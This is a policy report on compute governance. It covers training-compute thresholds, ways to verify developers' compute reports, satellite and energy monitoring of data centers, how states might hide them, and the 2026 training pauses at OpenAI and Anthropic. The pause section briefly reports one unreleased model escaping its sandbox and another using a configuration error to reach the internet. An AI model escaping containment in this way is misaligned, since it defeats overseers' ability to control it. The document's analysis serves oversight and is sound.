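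When a company fine-tunes another developer's model, it normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For an open model as large as Grok 4, the company could use about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP before becoming responsible, which is sixteen times the EU's reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't know the original figure, the limit is a third of the reporting threshold instead, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. A company that knows how much compute went into a model of this size could therefore do fifty times as much further training without becoming responsible as one that doesn't. The one-third test is only indicative, and the Commission would have good reason to depart from it in a case like this.

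The state laws are less detailed about how to count compute. They include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes along with the original run, but don't specify how to treat distillation or synthetic data. This gives a developer near 10^26 operations more room to choose a favorable counting method.

No training threshold covers the compute a model uses to answer questions after release. Developers can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute by letting it reason for longer, or by having it write a thousand answers and pick the best.

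### The argument over compute thresholds

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best-known case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More training compute tends to produce more capable models, which can do more damage. Developers can estimate how much compute a model will need before training it, when it can't yet be tested, and outsiders can partly verify the amount. A developer who uses less compute to stay under a threshold will usually end up with a weaker model.

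Training cost also rises with compute, so a compute threshold exempts small developers. At $2 an hour for an H100 and 40% utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $140 million, so a company that can afford either run can also afford to report it.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. They want regulators to use it as a first filter for which models to examine more closely, and to rely on tests of those models when deciding what safeguards they need.

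Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds are unreliable even as a filter. The relationship between compute and risk keeps changing, and small models often outperform larger ones. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the older Falcon 180B. Based on the published model sizes and token counts, Falcon used about five times as much training compute. Better data and techniques applied after training can also improve a model with little extra training compute. A specialized biology model could be dangerous even if it was trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. Hooker also finds no good scientific justification for the specific thresholds governments chose.

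She suggests thresholds that rise as the field advances, such as one that covers the top few percent of models each year, together with an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. A moving threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable. But a developer couldn't be sure in advance whether its run would qualify, and a model would drop out of coverage once others had grown larger, even if it was still dangerous.

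Supporters of the threshold can answer most of Hooker's examples if it only triggers a notice, because the developer of a harmless model above it then has only a few hours of extra work. Dangerous models below the threshold are a more serious problem. The EU can designate these individually, but the Commission won't receive a notice about them, so it has to find out about them in some other way. The states define a frontier model by 10^26 operations alone, and their definition doesn't allow for individual designation. Hooker's criticism therefore applies more to the state laws than to the EU's.

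Both papers are from 2024, and the kind of progress Hooker described has continued. The 10^25 threshold is now under review, according to the Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Compute is still the natural trigger for tracking large runs, which by definition use a lot of it, but it works much less well as a measure of danger.

### How many models are covered

The AI Office's August requests to more than 30 companies don't provide a count, because they concerned copyright and training data duties. Those duties apply to general-purpose models broadly, and the Commission's usual test for such a model is only 10^23 FLOP.

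Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and the number must have grown since. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26 FLOP.

Developers are far fewer than models, because one company may release several large models a year. Winter and Bullock's estimate of about five companies for the abandoned federal rule is a reasonable starting point for the state laws, which use the same threshold. The number has probably risen a little as larger runs have become common. An office that only had to read notices could handle even a few dozen developers, but checking the figures would take far more work.

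### Checking a developer's figure

A developer could leave out part of a run, use a low estimate of utilization, or describe training as exploratory research. Evidence from people who don't work for the developer is the most likely to expose this.

Chip purchases show which companies ought to have something to report. A developer with 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilization could cross the EU threshold in about three days and the American threshold in a month. If it has sent no notice, the authority has good reason to ask how it is using the chips. Purchases alone can't show that a developer has underreported its training compute, because it may have used the chips to serve customers.

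Cloud records are more useful because they show how long the chips ran. Suppose a developer reports a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and its cloud provider billed it for 10,000 H100s over ninety days. That is 21.6 million chip-hours, but the reported run should have taken only about 6.3 million. The developer might explain the other 15 million as experiments, safety tests and customer use, none of which count toward the reported total. An inspector would need the logs of individual jobs to check that explanation.

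Power bills allow a similar check on developers that own their data centers. The same 10,000 chips would use about 28 gigawatt-hours in ninety days, not counting cooling, and the reported run would account for only 8. The bill comes from the utility, so the developer can't easily alter it. EU providers must also keep technical documentation on a model's computing resources and energy consumption. The AI Office can request this documentation and compare it with the bills.

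An auditor with access to the weights can also check a report by counting the model's parameters. If there are 200 billion, a report of 9 × 10^24 FLOP implies at most 7.5 trillion training tokens. If the developer's training records show 25 trillion, it will have to explain the difference. This check works best for models that use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of them for each token, so the auditor would need to know that fraction too.

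Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor each year to check that they comply with the law, and violations carry fines of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to be too demanding. A developer that claims to have used just under 10^26 operations in training won't have to hire an auditor, so these audits can't catch companies that underreport to stay outside the law.

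The engineers who run a large training job know its size and whether an "experiment" on 10,000 chips later became the product, so they can alert regulators to a false report. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, according to Mätzler. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois has strengthened the rules for raising concerns inside a company. With a tip, inspectors can know which logs to request, which is especially useful when a developer runs thousands of jobs a month. Tips are less likely where the developer is a government laboratory, or where employees risk prison for talking to foreign regulators.

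## Watching rival data centers by satellite and by energy use

Chip records, identity checks and training-run reports all depend on information from companies, and a rival government can order its companies not to provide it. The government has more trouble hiding the heat from a large data center, because the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so anyone with a good satellite image can count the cooling equipment, estimate how much power the site could use, and then estimate how many chips that power could run.

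### From fans to chips

Epoch AI uses this approach for its public database of AI data centers:

1. Find a candidate. Leads come from company announcements, news stories, other databases, social media and Epoch AI's own earlier research. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they knew in Indiana.
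2. Check that it is a data center. The signs are rows of cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse may be just as big, but it has trucks and loading bays along its sides instead.
3. Date the construction. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free and frequent images. Each pixel covers about 10 meters, which is enough to show when builders cleared the land and put on the roof.
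4. Count the cooling units and their fans. This takes commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts the type of unit and the number and size of its fans into an amount of heat removed.
5. Work out the IT power, which is the power that the servers and network equipment use.
6. Work out the number of chips.

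The last two steps use these formulas:

IT power = heat removed per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overhead for other IT equipment)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The overhead in the second formula covers the rest of the server and the network. Epoch AI sets it at 1.74 for many chips. At that value, a chip that draws 1,000 watts needs 1,740 watts of IT power, so a site with 100 megawatts of IT power could run about 57,000 of them.

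Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a data center, so Epoch AI assumes that a new building holds whatever chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened.

### Checking an estimate in Omaha

At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and used its model to estimate their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, a flow of three gallons per minute carries away about 4.4 kilowatts of heat, so the flow in the permit corresponds to 211.7 megawatts, within 1% of Epoch AI's estimate.

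The permit confirms only the step of estimating heat from the fans. Epoch AI assumes that the peak power draw of a Google facility is 1.2 times that of its IT equipment. Cooling capacity falls between those two figures, so the building's IT power should be between about 175 and 210 megawatts.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents as of September 2026. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, which gives a range of 170 to 330 megawatts here. If it is right about the types of chip, that range corresponds to between 140,000 and 280,000 H100-equivalents.

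Misidentifying the chips could cause a larger error. Epoch AI thinks the site uses four types of Google's TPU. It projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site's power will grow by two-thirds and its computing power four and a half times. Each megawatt would then support 2.7 times as much computing as now. An analyst who measured the power perfectly but assumed the wrong generation of chips could therefore misjudge the site's computing power by more than a factor of two.

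The method has worked well on the sites where Epoch AI had reference values, producing estimates between 77% and 118% of those values. But the researchers had tuned the model on the same values, so this is weaker evidence of the method's accuracy than a test on new sites would be. Product specifications suggest that the cooling estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two.

Misidentifying the equipment causes worse errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips.

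Several sources together are more reliable than one. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Some of the estimates came from direct reports of the power capacity and others from counting cooling units or chips.

### Comparing company claims with images

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington research group that has long studied nuclear sites from space, used satellite images to check what two companies had said or promised. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* begins with a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the builder, Khazna, planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each.

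| Date | Khazna's announcement | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Work has begun; opening by the third quarter of 2025 | The outline of the site and disturbed ground |
| April 2025 | The steel structures are complete | Unfinished foundations |
| August 2025 | None | Steel nearing completion |
| November 2025 | None | The roof well advanced |

In April 2025, Khazna also moved the completion date of its "initial project phase" to December 2026, which FAS considers much more realistic. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

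The Ajman images showed that a company had exaggerated its progress. A government watching a rival will often have the opposite problem of detecting a data center that the rival is hiding. FAS thinks satellite images are better for following construction at a known site than for finding unknown sites or monitoring them once they are running.

Satellite images taken before a data center's roof goes on may show the floor layout and roughly how many rows of servers will fit. If analysts come to suspect the finished building, even years later, they can check the archived images.

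The second FAS case is Colossus, the data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI built for about 200,000 chips. The images show three substations. The local utility had reported that one could supply 8 megawatts and that another would supply 150. FAS inferred from the third one's size that it could also supply about 150, which fitted the utility's announcement that xAI had asked for another 150. Epoch AI's estimates for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

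The gas turbines at Colossus are the best example of outside observation changing a company's behavior. According to FAS, xAI's permits in 2024 were for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. A satellite image in October showed 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines xAI was allowed by then. The photographs were useful because they could be compared with a legal limit that an authority could enforce. A rival government would have no such limit or authority unless it had signed an agreement with the country it was watching.

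### Heat seen from space

Counting a data center's cooling fans shows how much power it could use. Thermal infrared images can show whether it is using any, because equipment gives off heat when it runs.

In December 2025, the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image, with pixels 3.5 meters across, of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The image shows heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and SatVu claims it makes clear which parts of the site are active. At this resolution, an analyst could probably tell whether one of Omaha's 5.5-meter fans was running, but couldn't count the much smaller fans on an air-cooled chiller.

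SatVu described the image as near-real-time. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the satellite most likely took it in 2023, since the satellite failed that December. SatVu launched a replacement in March 2026, according to FAS. FAS lists thermal images of data centers as a subject for future research, and much of the current evidence that such images work comes from companies that sell them.

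SynMax, one of these companies, gives a good example of what heat adds. Its *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone flight over a 50-megawatt unit that was due to start up in October 2025. The cooling equipment was already on the roof, so a fan count would have suggested a working data center, but all of it was cold. Drones get much closer than satellites, but they need access to the airspace, which a rival can refuse.

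A thermal image captures only one moment, and clouds can block it. Analysts also have to separate the machines' heat from heat the roof has absorbed from the sun, which is easier in images taken at night. Several images over a few months would show whether a site was in regular use, but a bitcoin mine might look much the same after its owner replaced the mining machines with AI chips.

### Permits, substations and electricity records

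Paper records can give more precise figures than images. In the United States, data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the permit lists the number and capacity of the generators. Operators often install enough backup to run the whole site at its peak, so adding up the capacities gives a rough estimate of its peak power use. This method is becoming less reliable because some of the largest AI data centers have far less backup than they need to run the whole site.

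Power equipment may also be some distance from the data center it powers. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that xAI put gas turbines for its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI judged from the turbines' apparent connection and Musk's posts that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running. Someone who looked only at the data center and the Tennessee permits could have missed the turbines.

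Electricity records could in principle reveal sites that nobody has spotted in images. A data center uses a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that many other customers have a high, steady load, including aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills and bitcoin mines. The US government has identified 137 bitcoin mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. Electricity records would therefore give investigators a list of places to look, and images could then rule out the smelters and paper mills.

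But those records belong to the utility. A government can demand them at home, and a treaty might let inspectors see them abroad. In a race, a government would need spies to steal a rival's records.

Even a perfect record of a site's power use wouldn't show whether its chips were training a model, which model it was, or who it was for. A monthly bill averages out the power swings that can reveal a training run to a cloud provider, and a satellite image shows only one moment. A 100-megawatt site would need about the same cooling whether it was training a military model or answering customers' questions.

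Knowing who owns a site may not reveal who is using it, because rental deals are often secret. Outside monitoring can still give an upper limit on how much training a site could do, and a change at the site can prompt closer investigation.

### Chinese sites

Epoch AI's database covered about 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025 and about 45% a year later. The second figure has a wide range, 30% to 78%, partly because the world total is an estimate. Most of the sites are in the United States, although Epoch AI accepts smaller ones abroad to make the database more balanced.

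The 45% is weak evidence of how many of China's sites Epoch AI found. About a tenth of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to China, so finding every Chinese site rather than none would change the world figure by only about ten percentage points.

Outsiders can study a Chinese site once they know where it is. Epoch AI has made an estimate for Huawei's data center at Horinger, and FAS includes an image of an Alibaba data center in Zhangjiakou, northwest of Beijing. As in the United States, the buildings are large and the cooling equipment is outside, but Chinese substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings, with only the cables showing. Access to permits also differs, because governments vary widely in what they publish. Epoch AI relies on permits for addresses, generator counts and expansion plans. Without them, outsiders may not learn of a planned site until construction starts.

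Smuggled chips are probably the hardest to find, because their owners have good reason to keep the locations secret. Epoch AI estimates that these chips make up about a third of China's AI compute. The US government may know much more than the public databases show, because it has better satellites and can intercept communications, but it doesn't publish its count.

According to FAS, high-resolution commercial satellite images start at about $15 per square kilometer. At that price, a single set covering China's 9.6 million square kilometers would cost about $144 million. Analysts can save most of that by searching only near large power lines and substations, but they would then miss a site with its own power supply.

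### How small a data center can be before it disappears

Smaller data centers look more like other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what satellite images would show for data centers of three sizes. The last column uses the ninety-day training run from the earlier examples, which takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Visible cooling | Similar buildings | Time to finish the example run |
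|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Few of the same size | 90 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 2.5 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | Very many | 25 years |

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters, which is small for the amount of cooling the chips need. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container and uses a kind of cooling unit found on 43% of all American commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

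The evidence for this limit is thin. It comes from one open study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. But the largest of those four had a capacity of only 3.2 megawatts, so the true limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten support the 10-megawatt figure by arguing that cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. They also acknowledge that intelligence agencies might be able to find smaller sites.

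The 5,000 H100s that could do the example run in six months would draw about 6.5 megawatts. Clymer's data has a gap around that level, so it doesn't show whether a satellite search would find the chips.

Recognizing a data center in an image is also easier than finding one in a whole country. Suppose a country has 200,000 large buildings, 20 of which are undeclared data centers, and a program recognizes all 20 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Investigators would have to rule out about 2,000 other buildings. The 1% is only an illustration, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't give a false-alarm rate for Clymer's program. This helps explain why FAS doubts that analysts can find even very large data centers without a lead, although Clymer's program recognized all the large ones it was shown.

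Whether 10 megawatts is good enough depends on what a government is looking for. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposed agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A thousand H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about a month, so enforcing the strictest limit would mean finding 1-megawatt sites. A 10^27 FLOP run would take 10,000 H100s more than eight years, and finishing it sooner would require a larger site, which would be much easier to see.

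A fixed power threshold becomes less useful as chips improve, because satellites detect cooling equipment, and the amount of cooling equipment depends on power use, while the danger depends on computing power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. At that rate, a site just under 10 megawatts could hold about two and a half times as much computing power after two years without looking any different from above.

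### Hiding a site on purpose

These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide. A government could build underground, use a building that already has a lot of cooling, or generate its own power to stay out of the utility's records. Scher and Thiergart note that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and that the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply that much. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if someone actively conceals them, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

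An underground site still has to release its heat somewhere, and digging it involves trucks, spoil and new roads that satellites can see. Analysts may then know that someone is building underground without knowing what they are building. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from pumps and fans, but someone has to place them near the site, so they are more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding one.

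Suppliers could also help reveal hidden data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) points out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, and that the companies selling them keep records. A large order of cooling equipment for a site with no known data center would be worth investigating. Baker and colleagues still expect well-guarded hidden sites, such as underwater ones, to be hard to find.

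The builders, electricians and engineers who work on a large secret site may be the biggest risk for whoever is hiding it, because each knows something about the project and any of them might talk. Scher and Thiergart think governments could have spies, whistleblower channels and interviews ready within a year. Smaller sites employ fewer people, so these methods also work less well there.

### The odds of finding a secret project

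Using several methods improves the odds of finding a hidden site, but by less if the same concealment can defeat more than one of them. Suppose satellites have a 50% chance of finding the site, electricity records 30% and informants 40%. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 21%, so the searchers have a 79% chance of finding it. Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and power records as independent. That seems reasonable for an ordinary site, but a government that builds underground and uses its own generators could defeat both. The searchers would then have only the 40% chance from informants.

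These odds also determine how much a government learns from a search that finds nothing. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a secret site. If a search that would find such a site 80% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If the search would find it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 15%.

Plan A, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a verified deal between the United States and China. The project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The project gives this range, quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, 80% confidence and assumes competent work on both sides. The range is equivalent to between 40,000 and 560,000 of today's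 roughly 40 million H100-equivalents.

Other published figures are similar, but they come from the same project, so they aren't independent. *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write the plan, says that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. In a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that countries could declare. The project's members acknowledge that they had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

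The estimate describes how much China could hide without leaving unambiguous proof, not the probability of detection. The United States might have strong suspicions well before it had such proof. Even the low end, 40,000 H100s, would draw about 50 megawatts at a single site. That is five times the size at which satellites can usually recognize a data center, so China would have to conceal the site very well or divide the chips among several smaller ones.

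## When one company or country holds back alone

If only one company pauses training, it doesn't have to prove it to anyone. Tracking could still show whether the pause is real and how much of a lead the company is giving up. A government that orders a pause also has to know whether its developers are still training models abroad.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had stopped some frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment. In September, another research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes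 frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. Earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

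Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice, for several weeks. It then delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. In October, when it filed to sell shares, it disclosed a delay of more than a month (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, 2026). On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the delay at six weeks or more and said no security incident had prompted it (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). The start moved from November to January. Smaller research runs continue and make up for some of the lost time, and Anthropic may extend the delay if its security isn't ready by January (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown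 in AI Development*, 2026).

The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is reasonable evidence that a delay happened, but it doesn't show how long the delay lasted or what the chips did in the meantime.

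### What a power reading or a report would have added

A power reading would probably have added very little. Suppose Anthropic had set aside 100,000 H100s for the delayed run. Leaving them idle for six weeks would cost about $200 million at $2 per chip per hour, so the company would use them for customers or smaller experiments, and the site would draw much the same power. OpenAI's September pause covered training and internal use, so chips that served customers could keep running. During the pause, the company also used computing power to run teams of AI agents that attacked its own defenses.

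Cloud providers could notice that the power and traffic patterns of a large pretraining run were missing, but they would have more trouble confirming a pause in reinforcement learning.

The EU's notice could show that Anthropic had planned a large run, but not that the run was late, because it doesn't include dates. If developers also had to report the planned start, the actual start and any long interruption, an authority could check a delay against cloud bills.

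Reports on internal models would also have been useful. METR spent about 11 weeks examining how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It learned of three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Amodei called for a slower industry in the middle of that period. He was asking companies to slow down together, so this doesn't show that he was insincere, but outsiders could not have judged Anthropic's pace from its releases alone.

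METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Even perfect reports of training compute would not have revealed the change.

### How far ahead is the company?

Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of rules for managing dangerous models, has tied a pause to having a significant lead over competitors. To apply that condition, the company has to estimate what its rivals have. If compute were the only difference between two companies, the lead would be

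lead in months = 12 × log(company's compute ÷ rival's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, so a company with twice its rival's compute is about five months ahead. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind has 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, so a competitor with 2 million could be anywhere from five months ahead to almost two months behind. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this estimate is too rough to show whether the competitor has a significant lead.

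The formula ignores improvements in algorithms and assumes that both companies put the same share of their chips into their largest training run. A company can also compare its rivals' released models with its own, but the released models may be months behind what the rivals use internally.

A company that would rather not pause can use this uncertainty as an excuse, because it can honestly say that a rival might be close behind. A chip registry would help with companies that use all the chips they own, but training-run reports would be more useful for a company like Google. The authority that received the reports could tell a company whether any rival had reported a run above a certain size, without naming the rival. Better information might also make a pause less likely, if it showed that the company's lead was smaller than it thought.

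The condition limits what Anthropic has promised, but the company can still choose to hold back without a clear lead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the share filing as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down further only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also disclosed the pretraining delay in that filing, so it was already doing a little more than that. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors that don't adopt them.

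### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeats these steps and outlines legislation. Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

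Two of the proposals for legislation would provide information that compute tracking needs. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that developers would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally. If they had to send these assessments to an authority, it would learn about large training runs at the start, even for models that never reach the market. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

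Anthropic is testing a shorter wait of 14 days, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security research. Chip counts and power readings can't verify that the model is used only for this research, because the same model could be used for other work on the same chips. Someone has to read the job logs and decide which projects count as safety research. Tech Trenches objects that the company currently decides this for itself.

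Embedded evaluators could do this checking. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can watch models in training and verify that a company is keeping its commitments. But it also says that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

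Secrecy could keep the public from learning much. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training details as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of research speed, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the companies are doing good things but falling short of full employee-like access because they have intellectual property to protect.

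Verifying a pause should require a company to disclose less than a study of its research methods would. An evaluator could read the company's logs and publish one sentence, such as "Anthropic started no pretraining run above 10^26 FLOP between 1 November and 10 January." Competitors would learn almost nothing about how Anthropic trains its models.

### When developers move abroad

A government that orders a pause can demand records from its own companies and inspect their buildings, so it can enforce registries, customer checks and training-run reports more easily than it could against a rival. But a developer could avoid the pause by training in another country.

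If the developer ships its chips abroad, a registry should show the export, and location checks could confirm where the chips went. But it may not need to ship any, because it could rent chips in a foreign data center and copy its data and code there. Every chip in the registry would then stay where it was. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 80,000 H100s six months at 40% utilization. If 28% of the world's roughly 40 million H100-equivalents are outside the United States, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of where recent sales went, an American developer would need to rent less than 1% of those foreign chips.

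Customer checks therefore matter more than the registry for catching a move. A domestic cloud company would see a customer give up a large block of chips, and a provider abroad would see a new customer rent one. The government would need both records to connect the two events. It could require American cloud companies to report on their data centers abroad, but it would need other powers over foreign providers.

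The US rule of November 2026 offers a model because it reaches foreign data centers through their chips. During a pause, Washington could extend it to American developers. The existing threshold of about 758 H100s would cover a large run long before it reached 80,000 chips. A smaller country that doesn't control the chip supply could order its developers to report their foreign training, but would have more trouble making a data center in Malaysia confirm the figures.

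A developer might also set up a new company abroad. Ownership records could reveal that the same people control both firms, but wouldn't help if engineers quit and took their knowledge to a foreign competitor. Customers abroad may have good reasons to rent more chips there, so a government would have to investigate before treating new rentals as evasion.

A country that pauses also has to watch its rivals, and the lead formula applies to countries too. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received about seven times as much of the AI compute sold since 2022 as China has. By the formula, that would put the United States a little over a year ahead. This figure is very rough, because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad and the formula ignores differences in algorithms. Still, it suggests that an American pause of a few weeks would use up a much smaller share of the country's lead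 over China than of one American company's lead over another.

### The first run after a pause

Hardware and algorithms can keep improving while large training runs are on hold. Researchers measure the combined effect as "effective compute", which is the compute used in a run multiplied by the improvement in algorithms since some earlier date. If the largest clusters grow to 2.5 times their size during a year-long pause and algorithms become three times as efficient, the first run afterwards could have 7.5 times the effective compute of the last one before the pause.

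At the same rates, shorter pauses lead to much smaller jumps:

| Length of pause | Growth of clusters | Gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 1.03 times | 1.03 times | 1.06 times |
| Six weeks | 1.11 times | 1.13 times | 1.26 times |
| Six months | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |
| One year | 2.5 times | 3 times | 7.5 times |

OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's delay are in the first two rows, where the jump is small. A year-long national pause would be more worrying. Without the pause, developers might have covered the same distance in four steps of about 1.65 times each, and could have tested every model before building the next. After the pause, they could take all four steps at once, and competitors that had continued in the meantime would give them a strong reason to.

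Research may slow down if developers can't run large experiments, and the gain from algorithms would then be less than threefold. A freeze on new chips would also shrink the jump, to threefold if algorithms kept improving at the same pace. But a freeze would be expensive. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, which it has to pay however its business does, so its computing capacity would probably keep growing through a pause.

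A government could instead limit the first run after the pause. Suppose the last run before the pause was the ninety-day example, with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and officials want the next one to have at most twice its effective compute. Since algorithms are now three times as efficient, the limit would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A cluster that had grown from 10,000 to 25,000 H100s would reach that limit in about 23 days. Officials could monitor the limit with training-run reports and cloud records. They would also need people inside the companies to estimate the algorithmic gain, because a chip registry would not show it.

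### Does visible restraint only reveal weakness?

A rival that can see a company or country pausing knows it has time to catch up. If the rival does not intend to slow down, the one that paused may have given away useful information for nothing.

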